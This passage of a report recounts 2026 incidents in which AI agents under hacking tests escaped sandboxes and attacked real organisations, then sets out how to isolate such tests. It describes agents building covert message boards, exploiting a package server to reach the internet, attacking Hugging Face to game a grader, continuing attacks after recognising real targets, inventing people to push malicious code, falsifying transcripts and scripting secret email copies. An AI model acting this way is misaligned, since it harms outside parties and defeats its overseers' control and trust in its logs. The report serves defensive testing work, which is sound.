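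Common standards would make results easier to compare. In October 2026, OWASP, a software security non-profit, published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, which divides the work into eight phases, from planning to repair. It calls for reproducible findings and measurable outcomes.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing in order to identify and reduce such risks. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Act does not specify how many attacks a developer must try, how long the testing must last or how much of the result the public may see. Developers therefore have to show regulators that they tested a model, but their tests can still vary widely in scope and effort, the problem that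 Feffer and colleagues complained about.

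## When tests reached real systems

Adversarial testing can do harm if the system being tested can reach anything real. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside companies' computers during tests of their hacking ability. The agents were supposed to have access only to imitation targets, but their test environment was connected to real systems.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI explains in its August report on the incident that it had switched off the filters that normally block such work so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access and could install software only through a server inside OpenAI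 that fetched packages from the internet. OpenAI at first described this environment as "highly isolated".

The agents should also have been isolated from one another. But they all used the same package server, and some discovered that they could leave messages on it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. Some also found previously unknown flaws in the server and used them to reach the internet. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part.

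Many of the agents that took part had tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts the number of such tasks at 198 out of 898. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents were looking for a way to fool the scoring program, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Most already had the right answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed the program would also check how they had found them, so the attack gained them nothing.

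OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. In early July the package server failed, and OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of it. The company repaired the server and resumed testing on 7 July, although the leaders handling the failure did not understand what the message board meant. By the next day, agents had built a new message board.

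Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to its agents' activity, and on 20 July it connected the agents to the attack, which had ended a week earlier.

OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym completely. By 23 July it had shut down everything that used the same family of research models, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

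METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 long transcripts, though they say the agents were often unreliable. They did not examine the incidents during training or how OpenAI responded, so the account of the missed warnings comes mostly from OpenAI's report.

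### Mistaken and deliberate internet access

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of these runs, the earliest in April, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. All six involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, an Israeli security company that tests models for several laboratories. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

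In four runs, the invented target shared its name with a real company's website. Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database. It eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it about an hour later. The third, an unreleased model, stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

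Mythos 5 had considered that it might be on the real internet but decided it was not, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the setting was staged. A model that wrongly believes it is in a test can do more damage than one that knows it is not in a test. Developers usually worry about a different problem, which is that a model will behave well because it recognises a test.

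Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 random transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

Other laboratories had similar trouble with Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models broke into a real website whose address matched the name of an invented target. According to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Meta said that one of its models exploited a weakness in another company's service after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May and ended each intrusion when it determined that the company was real. Google knew about this in July but disclosed it only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Willison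 (2026) records Google's view that the intrusions had done no harm and did not warrant an announcement.

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, he said the fix was straightforward and took less than a day. If so, a quick check of the connection before the tests would probably have revealed the mistake.

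AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, in which agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

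The activity began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had told the agents which simulated networks they could attack, but not what they could do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to complete without breaking the rules. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left online, so ten runs in 122 is not a reliable failure rate.

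EDRM (2026) adds a case at Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, whose list of permitted websites was too broad.

| | Internet access the testers intended | How agents reached real systems |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's own tests** | Software packages only | Unknown flaws in the package server |
| **Irregular's tests for four laboratories** | None | Wrongly configured machines |
| **Moonshot AI's test** | Listed sites only | An overly broad list |
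| **AISI's test** | Open | Directly, with few rules on its use |

AISI had deliberately left the connection open, so a better sandbox would not have changed the outcome. AISI says it had once judged this risk acceptable and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

### What an inert test needs

Suppose a company wants to test an agent that handles invoices. The agent reads email, looks up orders, writes to suppliers and makes payments.

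The agent must have no connection to the outside, even through another machine such as OpenAI's package server. The company can instead load the software and documents the agent will need before the test starts, but then it can't see how the agent handles pages it finds for itself, such as a website with planted instructions to send payments to a thief. If the testers forget to load something, the task may also become impossible, and agents with impossible tasks were especially likely to look for a way out of OpenAI's sandbox.

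The company's real records should be read-only. An agent that has to change records can work on a copy. Testers must remove any working passwords from the copy before the test and delete the copy afterwards. Because the copy doesn't receive updates from the real records, the test will miss some mistakes caused by out-of-date information. For example, a clerk might cancel an order while the agent is paying for it.

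Tests need to replace tools that act on the world with imitations, such as OpenAI's simulated tools and those in Nubank's simulator. An imitation payment service records the amount and replies that the payment succeeded, but no money moves. As in Nubank's tests, this may miss faults in the real service. For example, the real service might send the money but lose its connection before confirming, and an agent that tried again would pay twice.

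Testers should invent the accounts, names and addresses they use, and check that none of them belong to anybody. Internet standards reserve the ending ".test" for addresses that never lead to a real site, which would have prevented the confusion over company names. But an agent that sees such an address can easily guess that it is in a test. Invented accounts also lack the leftover permissions that real ones can have. An employee who has changed jobs twice may still have access to the payroll, and a test with a fresh account won't show what the agent would do with that access.

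Testers need a way to stop a run immediately, and someone on duty with the authority to use it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. That may be too slow for a large group of agents. In July, the agents posted more than 500 messages and files an hour on average. A safer rule would be to cut the connection automatically and investigate afterwards.

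Stopping a test early hides what the agent would have done next, as happened when test pilots took over from DARPA's dogfighting program. If Irregular had ended every run at the first contact with a real company, Gemini, which withdrew on its own, would have looked no better than Opus 4.7, which did not withdraw. When the target is an imitation, testers can let the run continue and see how the agents differ.

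Finally, someone has to check that the isolation holds by trying to break out from inside the test. This would have exposed Irregular's mistake but might have missed the flaws in OpenAI's sandbox. OpenAI says that it had tested the sandbox, and the agents then found flaws nobody knew about. Testers should therefore repeat the check with each stronger model and after each change to the environment. The check barely reduces the test's realism unless the agent notices the alarms and decoys. Testers might then see only how the agent behaves when it knows it is being watched.

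The log needs the same protection. It is the only product of a shadow run, and an agent should not be able to alter the record testers will use to judge it. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, where agents had disguised one command as another. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but the two findings may concern different records.

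### Predictors and agents

A model that only predicts needs few of these precautions. The triage model can assess the next patient without anyone responding to its last flag, so it works exactly as before when its output goes only to a log. It also won't try to get around this restriction, so the engineers only have to guard against their own mistakes.

An agent often can't continue until something responds to its last action. Suppose an invoice lacks an order number, and the agent emails the supplier to ask for it. In a shadow run, this email must not leave the company. If the system blocks it, the agent gets no answer and the test ends after one step. The testers could pass on the reply that the supplier sent to the human clerk, but that reply fits only if the agent asked the same question. If the agent makes the same choice as the clerk 90% of the time at each step, it will match the clerk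 at every step in only 12% of 20-step tasks.

The company could instead put the agent in the clerk's position at every step, ask what it would do next, and record the answer without carrying it out. This turns the agent into a predictor, which is much easier to isolate. But as in open-loop tests of driving models, errors can't build up from one step to the next. The test also wouldn't have shown anything like the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents spent days building on what they and others had already done. To study that kind of behaviour, testers have to simulate the results of each action.

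A shadow run with live web access can affect the outside world even if the agent never sends a message or fills in a form. For example, a web search for a supplier reveals to the search company whom the agent's employer does business with.

Agents may also recognise a copy of a system and look for the real one. In October 2026, the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to maths problems that did not exist, and told them never to give up. The problems were supposedly from FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a second-hand Russian account, about 40 agents probed Epoch AI's live website. The researchers then moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, but some agents recognised the copy and reconnected to the real site. Trajectory Labs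 said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch AI could not confirm. If the account is right, the researchers had not blocked the agents' access to the live site when they moved the experiment.

### Changes and later discoveries

OpenAI removed the package server from its test environment and is putting two independent layers of network controls around high-risk work. It now requires automated chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. The ExploitGym runs had no such monitoring. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but the company refined it with hindsight from this incident, so this is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a different incident.

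OpenAI is also training models to report a broken task and stop. In an experiment after the attack, it found agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software of its ordinary products. The bare test conditions therefore seem to have added greatly to the danger. Developers still need such conditions to learn what a model could do for someone who removed its safeguards.

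Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on its contractors. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary, adds that the company temporarily halted training. AISI is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, along with checks that each task has a permitted solution. It will also require staff to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default.

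Lahav and AISI still argue that controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet, may be the best way to test some models' hacking abilities. The argument has some force, because real attackers have the internet, and AISI saw agents deceive real people in a way it had never seen. But the maintainer the agent tried to deceive had not agreed to take part. AISI could have loaded the tools in advance and had its own staff play the maintainers, which would probably have revealed some of the same behaviour. If a test needs a connection, the testers should treat whatever controls it as a target, because OpenAI's package server was also a form of controlled access.

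More cases became public in the autumn, some from training rather than tests. Willison's log includes reports by outside researchers that OpenAI agents had exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis and had attacked RubyGems, a software registry, in May. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation found that OpenAI agents had edited its wikis and tried to exploit a note-taking tool. The same month, the *New York Times* reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Outsiders discovered several of these cases, so the developers' own disclosures are probably incomplete.

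On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed a case in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the company is unsure why. A log of sent messages would have shown nothing wrong, so anyone who runs an agent in shadow deployment also needs to record the files it writes and the actions it prepares but does not take.
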